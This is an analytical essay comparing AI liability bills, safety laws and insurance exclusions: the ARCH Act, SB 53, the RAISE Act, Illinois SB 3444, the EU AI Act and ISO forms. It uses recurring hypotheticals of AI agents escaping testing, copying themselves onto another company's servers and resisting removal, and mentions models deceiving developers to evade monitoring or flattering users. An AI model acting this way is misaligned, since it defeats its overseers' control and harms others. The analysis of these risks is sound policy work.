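The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill from July 2026 that any American state could adopt. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity and makes the developer strictly liable for all "catastrophic harm" that the model causes. Any of four results would count:

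- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries can be counted from a single event or totaled across all of one developer's models over any twelve months. Property damage is also totaled over twelve months. Infrastructure is the only category without a numerical threshold.

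The bill avoids several difficulties of the human-conduct bills in Rhode Island and New York. Nobody has to decide what the model knew or intended, because the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill also has no exception for malicious users, so a biological attack could qualify, although the developer might still argue that the attacker, rather than the model, caused the deaths.

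Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, but they would have to prove the scale of the harm. The bill lets anyone "suffering catastrophic harm" sue. No single person suffers 100 deaths, so a court would presumably let each family sue for its own loss once the total reached 100. Each family would then have to show that a model caused the deaths of its own relative and at least 99 other people. A class action would let the families pool their evidence, but the developer has most of the records. Outsiders' counts are rough. For example, Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful chatbot conversations has an elevenfold range.

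### A hundred deaths in a year

It is hard to tell from a total of 100 deaths what kind of danger caused them. If a developer has a billion users and each has a one in ten million chance of dying in a given year because of a model's error, the expected number of deaths that year is 100.

Those deaths could result from a hundred unrelated mistakes. One person overlooks a heart attack, another takes the wrong dose of a medicine, and a third eats a poisonous mushroom. Each mistake is a capability failure like the wrong diagnosis in example (d), and each family would ordinarily have to prove negligence or a defective product. Under the ARCH Act, the same mistakes together count as catastrophic harm because one company made all the models involved.

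The threshold also measures a model's popularity as much as its danger, as three invented developers show:

| Developer | Users | Fatal errors per year | Expected deaths | Reaches 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 1 per 10 million users | 100 | Yes |
| B | 50 million | 1 per million users | 50 | No |
| C | 50 million | 1 per 10 million users | 5 | No |

Developer B's model is ten times as dangerous to each user as developer A's, but only A is strictly liable. C's model is exactly as safe as A's but escapes strict liability because fewer people use it. Chance also affects who is liable. If a developer's models cause an average of 90 deaths a year, and the deaths are independent, the count will reach 100 or more in about 16% of years. Plaintiffs could have better odds than that because they may choose the day on which the twelve months start.

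Suppose that agents escape during testing, copy themselves onto another company's servers and resist removal for a week. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs $5 million. Unless that company runs critical infrastructure, this is not catastrophic harm. But it is a much better example of the danger described in the bill's findings, which include "an inability to eliminate that risk through reasonable care".

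The bill's separate capability test doesn't solve the problem. To count as a frontier model, a model must be capable of causing harm of catastrophic "character and magnitude", but catastrophic harm includes deaths that accumulate one at a time. Any general-purpose model with enough users could therefore meet the test.

There is a reasonable argument for counting harm over twelve months. A rule limited to single events would lead to disputes about where one event ends, and a developer could escape strict liability for a flaw that killed people slowly. The bill's drafters also point out that no victim can absorb or insure against harm on this scale. That is a good reason to treat a disaster differently from an accident, but a family that loses someone to a wrong diagnosis is no worse off because 99 strangers died of other mistakes.

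The bill may also do more than its drafters intended. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), frontier development is ultra-hazardous "but only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". The clause that declares the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law of this State" has no such condition, and another clause preserves all existing common-law claims.

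The company with the $5 million cleanup could argue that the legislature has already settled the hardest issue in an ordinary strict liability suit. It would then only need to show that an escape is the kind of harm that makes frontier development dangerous. The developer would reply that the whole Act is about catastrophes, and a judge could accept either argument. If the company won, the Act would in practice contain two rules, one based on the size of the harm and one on its kind. A state that adopts the bill should specify in the text which reading it intends.

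The bill's clause for open models is narrower than its general clause. It makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. The general clause has no foreseeability requirement or time limit. If a court applied only the narrower clause to open models, developers that cannot recall their models would face the weaker rule.

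### A list of pathways: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect the following January. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law combines a size with a list of pathways, meaning the ways in which a model might bring the harm about. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

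- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost exactly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

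The list excludes developer A's hundred deaths for two separate reasons. They arise from many incidents, and giving a wrong answer is not on the list. It also excludes the suicide in example (c), since encouraging someone to die is not on the list and a single death is not a large enough harm. The list does include an escape and help with a biological weapon. It therefore comes much closer than the ARCH Act to sorting kinds of harm as the harm-within-the-risk limit does.

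Both laws exclude some risks. One exclusion covers information that the public can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This wording addresses a problem in measuring marginal risk, because a developer can cite a textbook, but not a rival's model, to show that the information was already available. However, the exclusion covers only information. If a novice's experiment keeps failing, a model that spots the mistake has arguably given help that no textbook contains.

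The other exclusions cover lawful federal government activity and harm from the model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. Property can be intangible, so stolen data could count, but a fall in share value does not.

"Materially contribute" is a looser causal standard than courts normally apply to an individual claim. If a model raises the number of successful attacks by half, it has contributed materially to the risk, but the probability that any particular attack depended on it is only one third. An earlier version of the New York bill, which the State Senate printed in June 2025, attributed harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The final law omits this sentence, which would suit a liability statute better than "materially contribute" because it specifies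 what a court should compare.

The list omits several serious harms. The second pathway covers only unsupervised conduct, so an attack on a hospital qualifies if an agent carries it out on its own, but not if a criminal directs the model through each step. The list also omits harm from simple incompetence. If a model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and the resulting gas leak kills 120 people, the deaths would not qualify, because an accidental misreading is not murder and the model has not attacked anyone or evaded control.

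Small harms are outside the definition even when the conduct is on the list, but developers must still report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures a single person. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. So the California and New York legislatures recognized that a small incident can be evidence of a large danger, at least when the only consequence is a report.

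### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill used a similar definition for the opposite purpose. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers from paying for "critical harm". It defined this as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model "caused or materially enabled". The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human had committed it.

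A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. It would not have needed the protocol or the report if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice.

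Victims of the largest disasters would therefore have had to prove recklessness, while victims of smaller ones could still have sued for negligence. If an unsupervised agent injured 99 people, each could have recovered damages by showing that the developer was careless, but with one more injury, carelessness would not have been enough for any of them. SB 3444 would have made recovery harder at 100 deaths, the same threshold at which the ARCH Act makes it easier. Ordinary errors, such as most wrong diagnoses, would have stayed under the usual rules because they are rarely crimes.

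OpenAI supported the bill, and its spokesperson Jamie Radice said such approaches focus on "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while letting people and businesses use the technology (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told reporters that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026).

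Fernandez's phrase overstates the protection, since reckless developers would still have been liable, but the protection would have been easy to get. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests and safeguards, and the developer chose its own thresholds. SB 3444 would also have covered a disaster that kills 150 people, and a large developer might easily be able to pay damages for that. Liability might therefore deter developers from risking such a disaster, even if, as a supporter could argue, it deters nobody from risking a $200 billion one because no company can pay for it.

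The bill never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The legislature instead passed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which contains no such shield. It adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk and adds annual independent audits for the largest developers from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

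### Capability: the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or the risk's effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

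Researchers and the AI Act use "systemic" differently. Bengio and colleagues treat systemic risks as a separate category from malicious use and malfunctions, while a systemic risk under the AI Act can fall into any of these three categories. If a terrorist built a biological weapon with a model's help, researchers would clearly class it as misuse and European regulators would clearly class it as a systemic risk.

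The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter turns the definition of systemic risk into three essential characteristics: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its effects can spread at scale. Six further characteristics count in favor of treating a risk as systemic, including that it grows with the model's capabilities or number of users, develops quickly, or has effects that are hard to reverse.

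Signatories must always assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated computer attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

They must also look for other risks. Because of the named risks, OpenAI's framework for European and Californian rules covers more than its *Preparedness Framework*.

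The European definition is closest in form to section 519(2), under which even a small harm is enough for liability if it is of the right kind. Similarly, a risk can be systemic under the AI Act because of how far its effects could spread, even if they haven't spread yet. The $5 million escape is too small to count under the ARCH Act, but it is an instance of a risk that the Code names.

"Specific to" would be hard to apply in lawsuits, though. In a suit over the wrong diagnosis, the parties would still disagree about whether the harm came from the model's capability or from a lack of it. A developer could also argue that a break-in is not specific to AI, because human hackers broke into computers long before AI models could. Much would depend on how broadly the court described the harm.

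The definition also changes as the technology advances. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen may be among the most advanced when it is released but well behind a few years later. It would be just as dangerous, but the developer could argue that its capabilities were no longer "high-impact". The presumption based on computation reduces this problem but does not remove it. The common-usage requirement has a similar flaw.

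The single user's suicide in example (c) fits the Code's manipulation category poorly, because that category concerns large populations and powerful people. A developer would have to examine the case under the general criteria, and might conclude that the danger to vulnerable users grows with a chatbot's reach. The Code leaves that judgment largely to the developer, subject to review by the European Commission.

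### Five harms under four definitions

Applying the texts to the same hypothetical harms shows their differences most clearly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a column because their definitions match.

| Harm | ARCH Act: strict liability? | SB 53 and RAISE Act: catastrophic? | SB 3444: shield possible? | EU Code: named risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people die of unrelated wrong answers in a year | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
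| Escaped agents do $5 million of damage to a software company | No | On the list, but too small | No | Yes |
| A pathogen made with a model's help kills 40 people and harms nobody else | No | On the list, but too small | No | Yes |
| The same pathogen kills 200 people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model misreads a sensor at a chemical plant and 120 people die | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |

Only the larger biological attack gets the same answer in every column, but that answer has opposite consequences for the victims. The ARCH Act would spare them from having to prove carelessness, while SB 3444 would have made them prove something worse. The two biological attacks could involve the same model, advice and safeguards, and differ only in how well the pathogen spread.

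The chemical plant example shows how a list of crimes can omit a harm. SB 3444 might have covered it because the bill's crimes included those that require only negligence, while California's list is limited to murder, assault, extortion and theft. This omission matters less because a court might find that running the plant is itself abnormally dangerous. The victims could then recover from the plant's operator without the court deciding anything about AI.

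### Using a planning definition to decide who pays

SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act mainly require developers to assess risks, publish or document safety measures, and report incidents. None of them provides compensation to victims. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to report an incident or breaking the company's own safety framework. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Individuals cannot sue for violations of the three state laws, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains.

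The European Commission can fine companies under the AI Act, but an injured European has to sue under other law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. The EU's revised rules on defective products, which treat software as a product, apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They require the victim to show a defect, although a court can presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

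The planning laws could still affect American negligence suits, where breaking a relevant safety statute weakens a defendant's case. If a California developer ignored its own framework and its model then helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims could cite the violation as evidence of carelessness. A patient misdiagnosed by the model could not make the same argument, because the law was not written to prevent diagnostic errors. In New York, a developer would reply that the RAISE Act creates no private right of action and expressly lets it argue that someone else was responsible. But both laws preserve existing rights and remedies, so the question remains open.

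Using SB 53's definition as the test for strict liability would be a bigger step, and the word "foreseeable" would cause trouble. That word is harmless in a planning law, since nobody can plan for a danger they cannot foresee. In a lawsuit, though, a developer could argue that an escape by a previously unknown method was not foreseeable and so not covered, much as the employer in *Doughty* was not liable for the unexpected chemical reaction. Strict liability is most useful to victims in such cases, because negligence law offers them little help.

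Murder and theft, two of the crimes on the list, depend on the offender's state of mind, and SB 53 has no rule for attributing one to a model. That hardly matters when a company is listing scenarios to prepare for, but a jury would need something like the presumption in the human-conduct bills.

The threshold for the number of victims also has different effects in planning and liability laws. In a planning law, it determines which disasters warrant an expensive assessment by the developer. A company that prepares for an attack with 51 victims has also prepared for one with 40. In a liability law, the same threshold would leave those 40 victims without compensation.

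The definition of "critical harm" in Illinois's SB 3444 closely resembles the one in the June 2025 New York bill, with the same figures of 100 victims and $1 billion and nearly the same two pathways. The New York bill used the definition to identify the harms that developers had to work hardest to prevent, and would have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. But SB 3444 used it to identify the harms for which a merely careless developer would not have to pay.

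A legislature could still write a good liability rule from these materials by separating the danger of the activity from the size of the injury. It could declare frontier development abnormally dangerous because the listed pathways might cause mass casualties, and make developers strictly liable for any harm that occurs through one of those pathways. The rule would cover the escape and both biological attacks, but not the hundred wrong answers. Victims would have to prove causation and that the harm occurred through a listed pathway, but not that the developer was careless or how many other people were harmed.

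Without a minimum level of harm, however, the list would include trivial cases. Theft by false pretence covers an unsupervised AI sales agent that lies to a customer about a $50 product, which hardly warrants the strict liability that applies to dynamite. The legislature could require physical injury or a modest amount of damage, perhaps $1 million for companies, or remove ordinary fraud from the list. Either change would exclude some deserving claims, but far fewer than a threshold of 100 deaths would.

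A liability statute would also have to help victims get evidence of how the harm happened. Developers in California and New York have to report critical safety incidents to the state, but both states' laws exempt those reports from public-records disclosure. A family might not know that a model had evaded control until they had sued and could demand the developer's records. The statute could require the state to notify anyone injured by a reported incident.

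## Writing the boundary into insurance

A court can order a developer to pay damages, but a victim may be paid only if an insurer covers the loss. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard exclusions for AI, and some have written their own. These exclusions don't follow the harm-within-the-risk limit, because an insurer can exclude a loss when it doesn't know what to charge for it, whether or not the loss is typical of AI.

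### How a policy covers a loss and then excludes it

A commercial general liability policy is the basic insurance that American businesses buy against claims by outsiders. Coverage A pays what the business owes for bodily injury or property damage, and Coverage B does the same for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The insurer usually has to defend the business in court too. A list of exclusions narrows this broad coverage by removing some losses, such as most road accidents, which businesses insure separately. An insurer can add exclusions with an endorsement, a short document that changes the standard wording.

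Many insurance exclusions apply to injuries "arising out of" something, and courts often read those words to require only some causal connection. The harm-within-the-risk limit is narrower, so a driver who hits a tame bear asleep on a dark road has no strict liability claim. But if the keeper's policy excluded injuries "arising out of" keeping a bear, the insurer could argue that the crash would not have happened without the bear. The keeper might then owe damages for negligence and have no insurance to pay them.

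The phrase has limits too. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, which takes the side of insured businesses, notes that courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. Courts have ordered insurers to pay when the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If one claim in a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. Courts have also refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover the customer paid for, which could help a company whose entire business is AI. These limits mostly concern how remote the connection to AI is, and a wrong answer from a small, harmless model is as closely connected to AI as an escape by a dangerous one.

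### The January 2026 forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard forms that insurers across the United States can adopt. PropertyCasualty360 reproduces its three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for "'bodily injury' or 'property damage' arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'", and for personal and advertising injury arising out of it. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies on products and completed work.

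All three forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that has "the ability to create content or responses". Their examples are text, images, audio, video and code, but the list is open. The word "responses" could lead to disputes over coverage. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* gives autonomous vehicle accidents as an example of a loss that often fits existing liability policies. An insurer could argue that a car's automatic braking is a "response" by a system trained on data. The car's maker would reply that every example in the definition is a kind of content, and that courts resolve unclear wording against the insurer.

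The definition applies regardless of how capable the model is or who built it. Suppose a caterer uses a model to write allergen labels, one label omits peanuts, and a guest is hospitalised. Or suppose a builder asks a model to summarise scaffold instructions, the summary omits a brace, and the scaffold collapses. A careless employee could have made either mistake, and an ordinary liability policy would normally pay. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer has good grounds to refuse. The builder might still recover by showing that a foreman's failure to inspect the scaffold would have led to the collapse anyway.

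### The six examples under CG 40 47

The table assumes that the company that owes damages has a general liability policy. It shows what the endorsement changes.

| Example | Without CG 40 47 | With CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Break-in by agents under test | Covered only if something tangible is damaged; standard policies do not count data | Excluded |
| (b) Help with a biological weapon | Probably covered once somebody falls ill | Excluded |
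| (c) Suicide after encouragement | Probably covered | Excluded |
| (d) Wrong diagnosis | Perhaps covered; many policies leave professional advice to separate insurance | Excluded |
| (e) Fraudulent e-mail | Not covered, because the victims lost only money | No change |
| (f) Lorry accident | Not covered; motor insurance pays | No change |

The endorsement excludes the break-in and the wrong diagnosis for the same reason, even though the break-in is the strongest candidate for strict liability among the six and the wrong diagnosis is one of the weaker ones. The only reason it doesn't affect the e-mail and the lorry is that the policy never covered them.

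A visitor who trips over a cable in a data centre is a better test than the lorry of how broadly "arising out of" can be read. General liability policies are meant to cover accidents like this. The insurer could argue that the cable was there to train a generative model, but a court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably make it pay, since data centres had cables long before anyone trained such models in them. When the link to training is this remote, the exclusion and the harm-within-the-risk limit lead to the same result.

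### Broader exclusions

The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for three other kinds of policy, which cover lawsuits against directors and officers, claims over professional mistakes, and claims against people who manage benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the wording also includes "by any person or entity", so the exclusion can apply even if the insured company did not use AI itself.

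Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in almost the same words. That wording suits the Act because the Act then sorts systems by risk and leaves most of them lightly regulated. An insurance exclusion doesn't sort systems this way, so it applies even to a spam filter.

Berkley's wording can even affect the victims in example (e). Suppose a company's accounts department pays a swindler after receiving a convincing model-written e-mail, and shareholders sue the directors over weak controls. Tort law treats the e-mail as an ordinary fraud. But according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party made with AI, so the directors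 could lose their cover even though only the swindler used the model.

Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion requires a looser connection to AI but covers a narrower range of technology. As Policyholder Pulse quotes it, the exclusion removes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, which on its face requires no causal link. If an engineer sued over a faulty bridge had used ChatGPT to tidy up a covering letter, the claim would arguably "involve" generative AI. But Hamilton's definition is limited to systems that produce text, images, audio or synthetic data when a user prompts them, so it does not cover a spam filter.

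*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 AI threats. By their coding, Berkley's exclusion removes 39 of the threats from coverage and ISO's removes only three. ISO's count is low because they included only threats that the public wording directly names, and they warn that a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

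### How widely insurers use the exclusions

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, which may not mean 2,369 policies. By September the forms were on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). That is a small part of the American market and well short of the prediction by the co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately. A think tank found that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

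No court appears to have ruled yet on what the ISO wording means. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, said in July that no leading case had emerged. In December, Lyons (2026) still referred to "the coming coverage fights" in *Arising Out of AI?*.

Some of those disputes will be about older policies. Many liability policies cover an injury that happens during the policy year, even if the lawsuit comes later. A family suing over a suicide in 2025 could therefore seek payment under a 2025 policy with no AI exclusion. The developer could argue that ISO would not have needed a new exclusion in 2026 if the old wording had already excluded AI.

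Other disputes will be about how the plaintiff describes the case. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* observes that coverage usually depends on the legal nature of a claim, not the technology behind it, so one failure can fall under several policies, each with its own AI exclusion. Plaintiffs want an insurer to pay, so their lawyers have a reason to stress whatever the policy covers. In a suicide case, they might write less about the chatbot and more about managers who cut short the safety tests. That may not work against CG 40 47, which excludes the injury itself, however the complaint explains it.

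### Policies that cover AI losses

There is a small market for AI-specific insurance. The oldest product that Leung and colleagues list is Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018. A company that sells an AI system promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the promise, so payment depends on whether the system falls short, regardless of the cause.

Newer policies pay when someone makes a claim against the business. Testudo's policy, as Independent Agent described it before its launch, covers these results of faulty AI output: financial loss, defamation, intellectual property infringement, disclosure of private data, property damage and bodily injury. The injury must come from relying on the output or interacting with it. That requirement would fit a clinic whose model gives a wrong diagnosis, and perhaps a business whose chatbot encourages a suicide. It fits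 the break-in poorly, because the company whose computers the agents entered neither relied on their output nor chose to deal with them.

Testudo also refused, at least at first, to insure companies that develop generative AI or customise foundation models. It reasoned that these companies already had cover for technology errors. Fenwick reports that some insurers are now narrowing that cover too.

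The coverage limits are low. Armilla, another specialist, raised its maximum to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers $50 million and ties its cover to an audit. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs of a safety rule, so AIUC's limit would cover about five deaths.

Leung and colleagues found that insurers compete most readily over hallucination, copyright, data leaks and similar failures. They found no public product that covers losses across many insurers' customers when one widely used model fails. They coded what companies advertise, so the actual contracts may well cover less. An insurer can manage independent losses far more easily than losses that arrive together. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The insurer expects ten claims, or $10 million.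 If the clinics' errors are independent, the insurer will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clinics use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but once in a hundred years, on average, the insurer owes $1 billion.

So insurers are most willing to cover the kind of error that strict liability would leave to negligence law, and least willing to cover a disaster that would justify strict liability. This makes sense because a harm is easy to insure when it is frequent, modest and well understood, and those are also reasons to doubt that it is abnormally dangerous.

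### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power had this problem in the 1950s, when companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could cost more than any insurer would cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry insurance and caps what they can owe. The Congressional Research Service (2025) set out the amounts as of February 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
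|---|---|---|
| Primary | The private insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Secondary | The operators of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge | The same operators | About $0.75 billion |

The first two layers total $15.5 billion, and the surcharge would raise that to about $16.3 billion, consistent with the "more than $16 billion" pool described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*. The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, lets operators defer all or most of the second layer's premiums until an accident has used up the first. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

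The Act applies to a "nuclear incident", which federal law defines as an event that causes injury, illness, death or loss of property arising out of the "radioactive, toxic, explosive, or other hazardous properties" of nuclear material. If a lorry carrying fuel to a reactor runs over a pedestrian without spilling anything, that is not a nuclear incident. The definition puts the harm-within-the-risk limit into statute. It uses the same phrase as the ISO exclusion, "arising out of", but the phrase covers much less here because Congress attached it to the hazardous properties of the material rather than to the material itself.

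An insurer could copy the technique by excluding injury "arising out of a model's ability to design pathogens or evade its developer's control." The policy would then exclude the losses that nobody can price but still cover claims over the caterer's labels.

But a hazardous property is much easier to find in uranium than in a model. An inspector can measure radioactivity before an accident and look for caesium in the soil afterwards. A model's disposition to deceive shows only in its behaviour, which can change with the wording of a prompt or with whether the model detects a test. After a harm, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a bad answer came from ignorance or from a learned habit of flattery.

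An insurance contract would do better to name a model's abilities than its dispositions, because abilities are easier to prove. A test can show that a model is able to design a pathogen, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. Even with nuclear accidents, some questions remain open. Radiation settles whether an accident was nuclear, but a neighbour who develops cancer ten years later may be unable to prove that the accident caused it.

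The pool would also be harder to build for AI, because there are few frontier developers. If six companies each paid $158 million, they would raise $948 million. To match the nuclear operators' $15.0 billion, each would have to pay $2.5 billion after a competitor's disaster. Investors could supply more by buying catastrophe bonds, on which they lose their money if a defined event occurs. Leung and colleagues explain that these bonds work for hurricanes because everyone can see when one has struck, whereas nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure of a model's failure.

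*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that the government require insurance only against catastrophic AI risks. Trout favors a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by its only customer. An insurer facing an enormous payout has a reason to inspect its customers and refuse the reckless ones. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from such a rule, though he says the company did not fund the research. He also reports evidence for the opposing view, including cases of insurers underpricing risks to win business and rewarding customers for ticking boxes.

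Weil thinks Price-Anderson is the wrong model for AI because the public bears any loss above the cap. He regards that as tolerable for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so he thinks developers should carry the whole risk. This is a good argument against the cap, but it doesn't apply to the definition or the shared pool, which a legislature could adopt without a cap.

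### Harms too large to insure

If compensation were $10 million per death, even the nuclear pool would run out after about 1,600 deaths. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that developers pay for that risk before a disaster happens.

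In the interview with Filan, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million a life. If the system did some minor harm in a way that revealed this risk, its developer would owe $1 billion on top of the victims' losses. Weil then added a one in a million chance of human extinction, which would account for nearly all of what the developer owed despite being far less likely. With about eight billion people alive, it adds another 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, even before counting future generations.

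Ordinary tort awards for a death are less than $10 million, partly because in almost every state survivors can recover for their own losses but not for the value of life to the person who died. Read literally, this rule would set damages for a sudden and painless extinction at zero, since there would be no survivors. Weil doubts that any court would read it that way, but would like legislatures to change it.

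One developer may face many lawsuits, so the $1 billion has to be divided among them. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $1 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total of all such losses the developer is expected to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of this injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

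The next table applies the formula to three invented lawsuits against one developer. Weighted by the victims' losses, the average elasticity is 0.48.

| Lawsuit | Victims' losses | Elasticity | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company | $4 million | 1 | $833 million |
| Wrong diagnoses | $4 million | 0.2 | $167 million |
| Lorry accident | $2 million | 0 | $0 |

Under section 519(2), a judge has to put the diagnoses either inside the risk or outside it. Here they can be a fifth as closely connected as the break-in, which suits the mixed cases. If a model missed a heart attack because it had learned to flatter, training it to be honest might also make it less likely to deceive its developer, and the elasticity would be high. If it missed the heart attack only because it knew too little cardiology, the elasticity would be close to zero.

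Under a sliding scale, lawyers would still argue, but about the size of the elasticity instead of a label, and with more money at stake. If the developer persuaded the jury that the elasticity for the diagnoses was 0.1 and not 0.2, the punitive damages in that lawsuit would fall from $167 million to about $91 million. Plaintiffs would also need a valid claim for their own losses before they could get punitive damages, so the yes-or-no test would still apply to anyone who could not prove negligence.

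### Proving the risk

N is the hardest number to prove. Weil suggests testing the model for each route to catastrophe. One test would estimate the chance that the model can follow the route, and another the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, multiplying them would give the 1 in 10,000 in his example. The jury would have to estimate what a reasonable developer should have believed before release, without relying on hindsight.

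Experts' estimates of such risks differ by far more than a factor of ten. The award would be $100 billion if the chance of a million deaths were 1 in 100, but $10 million if it were 1 in a million. Weil answers that every policy on AI safety depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He also told Filan that juries need not be accurate as long as they don't lean consistently one way. But their errors are unlikely to cancel out if there are only two or three cases rather than hundreds.

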